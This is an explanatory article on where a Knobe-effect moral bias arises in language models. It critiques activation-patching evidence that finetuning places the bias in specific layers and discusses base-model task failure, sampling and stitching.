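# Where moral bias is learned in a language model: finetuning, pretraining and the layers involved

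## How a model is trained and how researchers look inside it

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, tend to call a harmful side effect of an action more intentional than a helpful one, even when the person foresaw the effect and did not care about it in either case. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the Knobe effect. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested models for it with short stories in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to make a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths. In other stories, the side effect is good.

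An asymmetry of this kind is a moral bias, meaning a systematic shift in moral judgement that comes from a feature the researchers treat as irrelevant to the question. Knowing at which stage of training such a bias appears, and whether it sits in particular layers of the network, has some practical value. A bias from the first, general stage of training will probably turn up in every assistant that developers build on the model, whereas a bias from the later stages comes from a much smaller body of training data. If a few layers carry the bias, someone might be able to edit them.

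### The stages of training

A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In pretraining, developers run the model on enormous amounts of general text and keep adjusting the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may produce an answer or more questions, since either can follow a question in documents.

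Finetuning is further training of a base model, and for assistants it usually has two parts. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. Preference optimisation then raises the probability of answers that people prefer or that a scoring model rates highly. In one common method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the model generates answers, a scoring model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, without a scoring model. The result of either method is a finetuned model, which many papers call "instruction-tuned".

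A base model and the model finetuned from it form a matched pair. *Decoded but Unused* (2026), a paper on moral framing, lists the architecture, tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), pretraining text and random seed as the things they share. If only the finetuned model shows a bias on the same prompts, the bias appeared during finetuning. To tell whether SFT or preference optimisation introduced it, researchers need checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from after each stage, which only some developers release.

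A bias that appears during finetuning may not have come from the finetuning data. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that finetuning mostly teaches it format and style. If that is right, finetuning could bring out a bias the model had already learned from the pretraining text. Researchers need to look inside the network to tell whether finetuning taught the model a bias or brought out an existing one.

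### From prompt to answer

The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 34 of them in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and 64 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba. Each layer has two kinds of parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) transform the vector at one position without any access to the others. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps,

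vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output.

This running vector at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the readout turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

Attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, and the model produces its answer from the last position. So anything in the story about Bill that affects the rating has to reach the end of the prompt, partly through the question that follows the story, as Laubrock points out.

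Each part of the network adds its output to the residual stream, and it favours "Yes" over "No" when what it adds points in that direction. The natural measure of this effect is the logit difference, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to the others. Probabilities distort the size of the effect, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

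### Looking without touching

Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and the simplest thing to do with them is to compare averages. Raimondi and colleagues record the residual stream at each layer for the harmful stories and for the helpful ones, average each group, and take the absolute difference:

δ(layer) = | mean over harmful stories − mean over helpful stories |.

Researchers make this comparison in both the base model and the finetuned one, and look for layers where the difference between the two groups is much larger after finetuning. A large difference shows that something separates the groups at that layer, but it could be the moral quality of the outcome or just the word "kill" appearing in one group. The method is useful for finding layers to test, but it is weak evidence that a layer produces the bias.

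A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations at one layer to predict a label, such as harmful or helpful, and score on examples it has not seen. High accuracy means that a simple rule can pick out the information from the activations, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BERT, an older language model. Probes could recover parts of speech from its activations with over 97% accuracy, yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. Probes of similar capacity also reached high accuracy on labels that researchers had assigned at random, so a probe can also score well by memorising. *Decoded but Unused* guards against one form of memorisation by keeping all versions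 of a moral dilemma in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe is never tested on a retelling of events it was trained on.

With both methods, researchers only observe the network. To learn whether it uses a piece of information, they have to change that information and see what happens to the answer.

### Changing an activation

In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched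 part of the model passes on information about the landmark that later layers use. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the results of this existing method depend on the details of the procedure, and found that they depend on them a good deal. An earlier study had corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its vectors, and had found factual recall concentrated in certain middle layers of the model GPT-2 XL. With noise, Zhang and Nanda got a peak two to five times as high as when they swapped in another landmark. They recommend the swap, because noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training data.

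The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. The reverse patch, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, tests whether the answer depends on the activation it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit. If an answer needs both part A and part B, restoring A alone has no effect, but breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either part is enough, breaking only one has no effect. A null result in one direction therefore does not show that a part is unused. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that a patch identifies one sufficient way to change the behaviour, and that calling it the mechanism requires further evidence that no other route has the same effect.

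The fourth tool is steering, in which the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the answers change as the vector's size increases. The vector is often the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts. Because steering is an intervention, it shows that later layers respond to that direction, but not whether the model relies on it without steering. The vector may mix several concepts, and a different vector might work equally well.

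### A patching experiment in numbers

Researchers often report a patch as a recovery score:

R = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt).

*Decoded but Unused* takes a hundred moral dilemmas from two works of fiction and presents each in a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version. The verdict score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". In the finetuned Gemma-3-4B, it averages about +0.10 for the sympathetic versions and −12 for the condemning ones.

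Take an imaginary dilemma with exactly those scores, and let the sympathetic version be the clean run and the condemning version the corrupt one. (The names are a convention, and neither version has anything wrong with it.) The full gap is 0.10 − (−12) = 12.1. Now run the condemning version, but at layer 20 replace the residual stream at the last position with the one saved from the sympathetic run. Suppose the score comes out at −5.7. Then

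R = (−5.7 + 12) / 12.1 = 6.3 / 12.1 = 0.52.

The patch has closed about half of the gap, and 0.52 is the average the paper reports for this patch. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean verdict. Scores can also fall outside that range.

R is mostly noise when the two versions start with nearly the same score, because the denominator is then close to zero. With a gap of 0.2, for example, a stray change of 0.1 counts as recovering half the gap. The paper therefore drops dilemmas with a gap under 2.

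Heimersheim and Nanda warn of a less obvious problem. A patch that merely destroys the model's preferences will move a logit difference towards zero. The clean score in the example is almost zero, so this damage would look like success. The reverse patch is the useful check because it starts near zero and has to reach −12. It averaged 0.89, which means a patched score of about −10.6 on the imaginary dilemma, and indiscriminate damage would be unlikely to produce that.

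The readout takes its input from the last position after the last layer, so replacing the whole residual stream there gives R = 1 by construction. High recovery at layer 20 means that the relevant information has reached the last position by that layer, but much earlier layers may have computed it.

One more limit has come into focus only recently. Suppose that patching a part moves the logit difference by 0.5. Would it still do so after someone had changed an earlier part? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot answer this. Write Y(u, v) for the score with the earlier part set to u and the later part set to v, with 0 for a part left at its clean value. The quantity to measure is then

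Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0),

which is zero when the two effects simply add. In a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small it was typically 2.62% of the later part's usual effect, so there the assumption held up nicely on average. One circuit for completing names, in a small model from 2019, is thin ground for assuming the same of moral judgements.

Papers seldom discuss assumptions like this one. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited a small, hand-picked sample of ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than their methods support.

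### Patching between two models

Patching between two prompts in one model can't directly show what training changed, because both runs use the same weights. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) instead kept the prompt the same and changed the model. The models had to remember what was in which box ("The apple is in Box F" and so on, then "Box F contains the"). The base model, Llama-7B, got 66% right, and Goat-7B, a version finetuned on arithmetic, got 82%. The researchers ran the same prompt through both models and copied the outputs of selected attention heads from Goat-7B into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name was enough to raise the base model's accuracy to Goat-7B's.

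This method is called cross-model patching. It traces a difference that training made, whereas an ordinary patch between a sympathetic and a condemning version traces a difference between the prompts. Prakash and colleagues concluded that finetuning had strengthened a mechanism already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user. The attention heads that carry the user's stated opinion already had an effect in the base model Llama-3.1-8B, but the effect of the ten strongest more than doubled after finetuning, from 0.051 to 0.116. A bias can therefore depend on both stages, with pretraining supplying the mechanism and finetuning strengthening it.

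Cross-model results are easy to over-interpret, however. If a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at layer 12, at every position, the resulting hybrid joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other, which is called model stitching. A bias that disappears under this patch may come from any of those lower layers.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, proposes running all four combinations of lower and upper layers from the base and finetuned models, to test how much the effect of the finetuned upper layers depends on the layers below them. Zhou measured how strongly each combination favours the finetuned model's next word over the base model's, at the first point where the two models disagree. Across five matched pairs, swapping in the finetuned upper layers increased this preference by 0.76 logits on top of base lower layers and by 2.44 on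 top of finetuned ones. So most of the upper layers' effect depended on earlier layers that finetuning had also changed. OpenMath2, a model finetuned on mathematics, was an exception, with figures of 3.43 and 3.28.

A second worry is that the two models might encode the same information along different directions, which would make activations patched from one meaningless in the other. *Decoded but Unused* does not compare directions across checkpoints for this reason. That seems overcautious for matched pairs. When Zhou fitted the best rotation from one model's activations to the other's and repeated the analysis, the average interaction (the second figure minus the first) went from 1.609 to 1.615.

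A patch from another model also carries over everything else that training changed, including how the model follows instructions and formats numbers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of arithmetic, corrects for this by subtracting the effect of a control patch, taken from the other checkpoint on the same problem. The remaining effect is due to the difference between the problems rather than the change of model.

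### Represented, used, expressed

Much of the disagreement about moral bias comes from confusing three claims. The first is that the model represents a moral distinction, so a probe can distinguish harmful stories from helpful ones. Any model that can follow the stories should represent this distinction, and doing so is not a bias. The second is that the distinction affects the model's judgement, so changing it inside the network changes the verdict score. The third is that the biased judgement appears in the output, where a user could see it.

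A model can contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Laubrock tested whether models can judge the truth of statements with and without a negation. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly from every model, base or finetuned, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were finetuned. A patch can also have a large effect on a model's judgement without changing its answer. In the imaginary dilemma, the patch moved the score from −12 to −5.7, but the model would still have said "No".

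An unbiased output also proves little about a base model. The model may rate every story near the middle of the scale because it does not follow the rating task, even though its activations already encode the distinction. A little training may be enough to connect that distinction to its answers. When Laubrock added 2,000 examples that correctly labelled news texts as written by a person or an AI to otherwise identical finetuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages, while the results of probes on the texts themselves hardly changed.

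## The Knobe effect before and after finetuning

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story. The vice-president of a company tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. Some participants read this version, and the others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". All participants then judged whether the chairman had brought about the effect intentionally. Of those who read the harm version, 82% said he had, while 77% of those who read the help version said he had not.

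Knobe ran a second experiment with 42 people, using a military story to test whether the result depended on the corporate setting. A lieutenant who only wants to take a hill sends soldiers there, knowing that this will move them into enemy fire in one version and out of it in the other. 77% of participants called the harm intentional, while 70% said the benefit was not intentional. Participants in both experiments also rated how much blame or praise the chairman or the lieutenant deserved, from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the effect intentional. Knobe suggested that people's greater willingness to blame than to praise might explain the asymmetry.

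Later studies have mostly found the same thing. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, of whom 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. One exception is an Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Measuring the replicability of the Knobe effect"), which tested sixteen stories on 416 students and found the asymmetry in none of them, though only 26 students read each story.

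### Error or ordinary usage

Whether "bias" is the right word depends on why people answer this way. Law and moral philosophy traditionally assume that we first work out what someone intended and then decide how much to blame them. If people instead start from how bad the outcome was and let that influence their judgment of the intention, they are reasoning in the wrong order, and it is fair to call this a bias.

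Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, found some evidence of this. In one experiment, with data from 16 people, stronger emotional reactions to harmful outcomes went with higher ratings of intentionality. Emotion made no difference to the ratings of helpful outcomes, which were lower when people thought the behaviour was rare. Zucchelli, Starita and colleagues (2019), in *Intentionality attribution and emotion*, found a weaker Knobe effect in people with high alexithymia, a trait that involves difficulty in processing emotions.

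If people call harmful side effects intentional because they judge hastily, careful thinkers should do so less. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2025), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, tested 172 people and found that those who described themselves as more rational or more open-minded thinkers rated harmful side effects as less intentional, with correlations of about −0.3. However, scores on a set of logic puzzles did not predict the ratings, which fits poorly with the idea that better reasoning corrects a mistake.

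The rival view is that people who answer this way are using the word correctly. Replying to critics, Knobe argued that moral considerations help shape how people use "intentionally" in ordinary language. In one version of this view, people compare the agent's attitude with the one they expect of a decent person. They expect some reluctance to harm the environment and some wish to help it, so the same indifference is too favourable towards the harm and not favourable enough towards the help. Some experiments also count against the error view. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not mediate the effect. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) uses three studies designed to reduce mistakes to challenge error accounts of a parallel asymmetry in judgements of what the agent knew. In one study, participants saw the harm and help cases side by side.

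The review *Moral judgment as information processing* offers another, more deflationary explanation. Someone who is indifferent to causing harm reveals more about their attitudes than someone who is indifferent to causing a benefit, because most people would try to prevent the harm. The two chairmen may therefore not have the same attitude. When researchers made the harming chairman less welcoming of the outcome and the helping chairman more welcoming of it, people judged the two actions equally intentional. When participants could choose other descriptions, they rarely picked "intentionally" in either case, and instead said that the chairman had brought about the outcome knowingly. This matters for tests on language models, which usually offer the model a single question about intention and a scale.

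These disagreements affect whether a model should show the asymmetry. If the asymmetry is an error, a model without it judges better than most people. If it is part of the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", a model without it has failed to learn what the word means. On the second view, researchers are wrong to treat the goodness of the outcome as irrelevant.

It is also unclear what rating an unbiased judge would give. Ngo and colleagues tried a neutral story, in which the chairman knows that a plan will turn a product yellow and doesn't care. Its ratings fell between those for the harmful and helpful stories. A model could lose its asymmetry by rating every story like the harmful ones, the helpful ones or the neutral one, and we couldn't distinguish these cases from the size of the gap between harm and help ratings.

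### Ratings from six matched pairs

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) reran eight psychological studies, including work on intentionality, on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat. How closely the models agreed with people varied from study to study, and the models often showed larger effects than people did. All four models were finetuned, whereas Raimondi and colleagues also tested base models.

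They used the 80 stories that Ngo and colleagues had written, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. Each prompt gives a story, asks for the rating from 0 to 10 and ends with "Answer:". The researchers put every story to every model 283 times. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token, choosing it at random between 0.85 and 1.15. The size of the Knobe effect is then

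Δ = mean rating of harmful stories − mean rating of helpful stories.

| Model | Δ in the base model | Δ in the finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The effect is larger after finetuning in all six pairs, and it is small or absent in the base models. Raimondi and colleagues also say that the effect grows with model size. This is true of the three Gemma models, but the smaller of the two Llama models has the larger effect, by only 0.10.

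In Gemma-2-27B, finetuning raised the mean intentionality rating for harmful stories from 4.83 to 9.83 and slightly lowered the mean for helpful ones, from 4.44 to 3.76. The finetuned model gives nearly every harmful side effect almost the maximum rating. In Llama-3.2-1B, both means rose, from 3.63 to 6.97 for harmful stories and from 3.68 to 5.27 for helpful ones. Harsher judgment of harm alone would not explain the rise for helpful stories, so the way this model uses the scale must have changed for all the stories.

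For comparison, Raimondi and colleagues give a human effect of 3.15, from averages of 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help. These averages come from 22 participants in the study by Zucchelli and colleagues, who rated 20 of the 80 stories. That study compared people with low and high alexithymia, and the size of the effect differed between the two groups, so the human average depends on who the 22 were. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues found a similar effect. Their participants averaged 5.23 for harm and 2.82 for help on a scale from 0 to 7, and the gap is about a third of the scale in both studies. Still, 22 people are too few to conclude that Llama has half the human bias and the largest Gemma twice as much, and the latest version of the paper by Raimondi and colleagues treats the comparison as qualitative only.

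### Whether the base models did the task

The paper's abstract states that the models learned the bias during finetuning. The measured effect is larger after finetuning. But finetuning introduced the bias only if the base models were judging the stories and finding no difference between them, and they may not have been judging the stories at all.

The base models' average ratings all lie between about 3.5 and 5.6, for both harmful and helpful stories. A program that ignored the story and picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 in both conditions and show no Knobe effect. A base model may well produce a number after "Answer:" because the prompt asks for one, even if that number has little to do with Bill and the gadget. Several of Laubrock's base models likewise gave answers regardless of what those answers represented.

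Even a partial failure would hide a large bias. Suppose that a base model takes the story into account in a fraction p of its answers and otherwise picks a number that has nothing to do with it. Suppose also that, whenever it does take the story into account, it is exactly as biased as the finetuned model. Then

Δ(base) = p × Δ(finetuned).

For Gemma-2-9B this gives p = 0.51 / 3.83 = 0.13. So a base model that had the full bias but judged the story in only about one answer out of eight would produce the number in the table. For Mistral-7B, p would be about 0.04. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the ratings fit this explanation as well as they fit a base model without the bias.

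Base models learn from human writing, so one might expect them to pick up a human asymmetry. An earlier version of Raimondi and colleagues' paper called its near-absence surprising, while the latest version calls it noteworthy and offers an explanation. The result is even more surprising if Knobe is right that the asymmetry belongs to the ordinary use of "intentionally", because pretraining trains a model only to predict which words people use. In that case, one should suspect the measurement before concluding that the base model never learned the pattern.

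A few extra stories would help show whether a base model lacks the bias or just can't do the task. In one, Bill wants to break a window, throws a brick at it and breaks it. In another, he trips on the stairs and knocks over a vase he hadn't seen. Anyone who understands the question will rate how intentional the act was near 10 for the first story and near 0 for the second. If a base model does the same but still rates harmful and helpful side effects alike, it can do the task and lacks the bias. If it rates the brick and the vase about 4.5 each, we can't use its answers about side effects to judge whether it has the bias.

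These stories also provide a better measure of the effect:

relative effect = (harm − help) / (intended − accidental).

An imaginary base model might have a Knobe effect of 0.5. If its ratings of intended and accidental outcomes differ by 8 points, the relative effect is 0.06, and the bias is slight. If they differ by only 1 point, the relative effect is 0.5, and the bias is half as large as the range the model uses. If finetuning then raised the effect to 4 and the range to 8, the relative effect would still be 0.5. Finetuning would have changed how the model answers but not the relative size of the bias.

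Some of the accident stories should be as grim as the originals. If Bill had no idea that the gadget would kill babies, he did not kill them intentionally. A finetuned model that still answers 9 is reacting to the grim wording, so its high ratings for foreseen harm may not depend on what Bill knew. Researchers could also reverse the scale, so that 0 means fully intentional, to catch a model that associates bad events with high numbers. Ngo and colleagues swapped the ends of the scale from trial to trial for their human participants, whereas Raimondi and colleagues used one fixed format.

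Putting a few solved examples before the question may also teach a base model the task without finetuning. The examples would have to be ones that don't involve side effects, or they might teach the asymmetry along with the format. If the Knobe effect then appeared in the base model, finetuning could not have been its source.

Raimondi and colleagues kept the wording fixed because small changes of wording alter people's judgements. With models there is another worry. The chairman's story has been in circulation since 2003 and the 80 stories since 2015, so a finetuned model's human-like ratings could partly reflect training text about them. Newly written stories would reduce that risk. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) illustrates the problem. It tested four models, including Llama-3.1-70B, on 30 moral scenarios that were probably in their training data or close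 to it, and the models agreed well with people. The researchers then reworded the scenarios to change their meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two alike.

The paper's best-known result is that copying activations from the base model into a single layer of the finetuned model removes the effect. The doubt about the base models applies to this result too, because activations from a model whose answers didn't depend on the question might also remove the effect.

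### One model sampled 283 times

Raimondi and colleagues chose 283 runs to match the number of people in the first experiment by Ngo and colleagues, but those people rated only 30 of the 80 stories, in longer versions and on a scale from 1 to 8. Only the 20 volunteers in the brain-scanning experiment rated all 80, and the analysis left out four of them.

The greater difficulty is that all 283 runs of Llama come from one set of weights, so they can't stand in for 283 different people. More runs give a more precise estimate of how that model answers those stories, but not of how it would answer other stories or how other models would answer. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports an extreme case, in which hundreds of runs of GPT-3.5 on Knobe's survey were roughly like one respondent with firm opinions. Every run gave the highest level of blame for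 the harmful side effect, and 99.2% gave the highest level of praise for the helpful one, where Knobe's human participants had given very little. The answers were so uniform that the study could not carry out its planned analysis.

The statistical tests in the paper by Raimondi and colleagues nevertheless treat runs as participants. For Gemma-2-27B, comparing the base and finetuned models gives a very large value, t(282) = −51.5. But t in this test grows with the square root of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs would push it to about −163, even with the same models and stories.

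Even as samples from one model, the runs do not look fully independent. A rating between 0 and 10 can have a standard deviation of at most 5, so the average of 40 independent ratings can have a standard deviation of at most 5/√40 = 0.79. For the helpful stories in the finetuned Gemma-2-27B, the paper reports a standard deviation of 1.76 across runs. If the paper describes that figure correctly, the 40 ratings within a run must have tended to rise and fall together. The shared temperature or the fixed random seed may be partly responsible.

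The latest version of the paper acknowledges part of this, stating that the samples are "not intended to simulate 283 independent agents" and serve to explore the range of a model's possible outputs. But its tests still use the 283 runs as their units. Using the stories as the units would be more useful, because it could show whether the effect holds across most of the 40 pairs or comes from a few gruesome ones. Ngo and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem, because one person's ratings resemble each other, and they used a statistical model that accounts for this.

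The better evidence that finetuning matters is that the effect grew in all six matched pairs. If finetuning were equally likely to raise or lower the effect, all six would rise one time in 64. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because three of the pairs are Gemma models and two are Llama models, and models from the same developer probably share much of their finetuning data. Raimondi and colleagues leave open whether supervised finetuning or preference optimisation caused the increase.

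## Replacing one layer's activations to remove the Knobe effect

After the behavioural test, Raimondi and colleagues looked for the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B at which harmful and helpful stories produce different activations. They then replaced activations in each finetuned model with those of its base model, one layer at a time. With the best choice of layer, the Knobe effect fell to zero or almost zero in all three models. They concluded that finetuning puts the bias into a specific set of mid-to-late layers. The measured effect did drop, but this is much weaker evidence about where the bias is located than it seems.

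### Where harmful and helpful stories differ

The first experiment compared the average residual streams for harmful and helpful stories, component by component, at the last token of the prompt. The differences were small at every layer in the base models but large in the middle and late layers of the finetuned models. Raimondi and colleagues took this as a sign that those layers cause the bias.

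These raw differences are hard to compare across layers because every layer adds to the residual stream and the vectors usually get longer with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic, measured the vectors' average length at five layers in each of three base models. From the first of these layers to the last, it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J and 8.8 in a Llama model.

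Suppose the harmful and helpful averages differ by 5% of the vector's length at every layer of a finetuned model, and by 0.5% at every layer of its base model. If the length grows from 10 to 88 across the layers, the raw difference grows from 0.5 to 4.4 in the finetuned model and from 0.05 to 0.44 in the base model. On a shared colour scale, the base model would look almost blank and the finetuned model would seem to have its bias in the late layers, even though finetuning had multiplied the difference by ten at every layer. Growth with depth could therefore explain why the differences appear late, but not why they are larger in the finetuned models than in the base models, since the vectors grow in both.

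It is less clear how large the correction should be. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and notes that a few very large components can account for most of a vector's length while staying roughly constant across prompts. Subtracting one average from the other cancels these components, so the difference does not necessarily grow as fast as the length.

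Dividing by the length is still a reasonable first step, because each layer similarly rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before using it. The layer also multiplies the vector's components by learned weights. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), these weights grow with depth in 16 pretrained models, which would undo part of the rescaling. It would be safest to compare the vectors after both operations, in the form the layer uses.

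Chance alone would also produce some difference between the harmful and helpful averages. For two random groups of 40 stories, the averages of a component typically differ by about 0.18 of its standard deviation across stories. If the stories' vectors spread out more in later layers, these chance differences grow too. Shuffling the harmful and helpful labels and repeating the calculation would give the chance level for each layer. Raimondi and colleagues report the raw differences without correcting for chance, so it is unclear whether the mid-to-late concentration would remain if they did.

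Even a corrected difference would not show which layer produced it, because a difference added at layer 8 is still there at layer 20 unless a later layer removes it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures what each layer adds by subtracting the vector before the layer from the vector after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the additions become much smaller relative to the residual stream near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. The same subtraction would show which layers of the finetuned models add to the gap between harmful and helpful stories and which only pass it on.

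The small differences in the base models are also consistent with those models not judging the stories at all. A model that picks a number regardless of the story need not carry much information about the side effect to the position where it answers.

### The patching algorithm

The second experiment is an intervention, and therefore potentially much stronger evidence. For a chosen layer *l*, it goes as follows:

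1. Run a story through the base model and save the residual stream after layer *l*.
2. Put this residual stream into the finetuned model in place of its own, and let the finetuned layers from *l* + 1 onward finish the run.
3. Record the rating from 0 to 10.
4. Do the same for all 80 stories and calculate the Knobe effect from the ratings.

The researchers repeated this for every layer. The table gives the smallest effect they found in each model, along with the effects in the unpatched models.

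| Model | Finetuned | Smallest effect after patching | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.83 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The patch replaces the whole residual stream at layer *l*, so the procedure is model stitching, with the base model up to layer *l* and the finetuned model above it. After a patch at layer 20, deleting the first 20 layers of the finetuned model would not change the rating. The paper's abstract describes this as patching "just a critical layer", which makes the change sound smaller than it is.

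Patching after the last layer produces the whole base model with the finetuned model's readout, so its Knobe effect should be close to the base model's. Laubrock checked this on other tasks by joining pairs of checkpoints at the very bottom and the very top. The results were measured in d′, which is how well a model's answers separate two classes. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a negative value means the answers tend to favor the wrong class. In 15 of 16 cases, the stitched model's d′ was within 0.05 of the value for the model that supplied the layers.

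So the smallest effect over all layers could hardly have been much larger than the effect in the base model. The search was bound to find at least one layer whose replacement removed most of the bias, wherever finetuning had introduced it. It would also have found such a layer for any other behavior that finetuning added, such as answering like a chat assistant.

### Two biases with the same minimum

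Take a model with 32 layers and a Knobe effect of 1.6, and assume that the base model has no effect and that each finetuned layer adds its own share. Write c(*k*) for the share of layer *k*. A patch after layer *l* removes the shares of all layers up to *l*, which leaves

E(*l*) = c(*l* + 1) + c(*l* + 2) + … + c(32).

Each layer contributes 0.32 if the bias comes equally from layers 14 to 18, and 0.05 if it comes equally from all 32 layers.

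| Patch after layer | Effect left if layers 14–18 write the bias | Effect left if all layers write it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 13 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 18 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 |

Both models would have a smallest remaining effect of 0.00, although the bias sits in five neighbouring layers in the first and is spread across all layers in the second. Only the shape of the curve distinguishes them. In the first model, the curve stays flat, drops steeply and then flattens again, while in the second it falls in a straight line. Under these assumptions, each layer's share is the drop from the previous layer's value, c(*l*) = E(*l* − 1) − E(*l*).

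*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) patches activations layer by layer between prompts with different instructions and records how often the answer flips. To quantify the shape of the resulting curve, it divides the curve into two stretches, each described by its mean, and picks the split with the smallest squared error. This method finds a break even in a straight line. Splitting the second model's curve in the middle, for example, would account for about three quarters of its variance. Researchers who claim that a bias is localised should therefore show that a step fits the curve clearly better than a line does.

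Laubrock's work on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gives an example of an informative curve. The base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, ordered true and false statements the wrong way round (d′ = −0.87), while the SFT version reached the maximum possible score (4.15). With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, the score was still 4.15. It fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16. When the lower layers came from the SFT model instead, the score was 1.21 with 8 SFT layers and 4.15 with 12. The change therefore depends mainly on layers 9 to 16 and partly on the layers below.

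### Reading the heatmap

Raimondi and colleagues present their curves as a heatmap, where each cell's colour shows the Knobe effect after a patch at that layer. They give the minimum as a number, but the colours make it hard to tell whether the effect changes suddenly or gradually across layers.

The latest version of the paper patches layer 11 in Llama, 15 in Mistral and 19 in Gemma when testing the models on other tasks, and it describes the remaining Knobe effect at those layers as low. Llama and Mistral have 32 layers and this Gemma model has 42, so all three layers are in the first half of the network.

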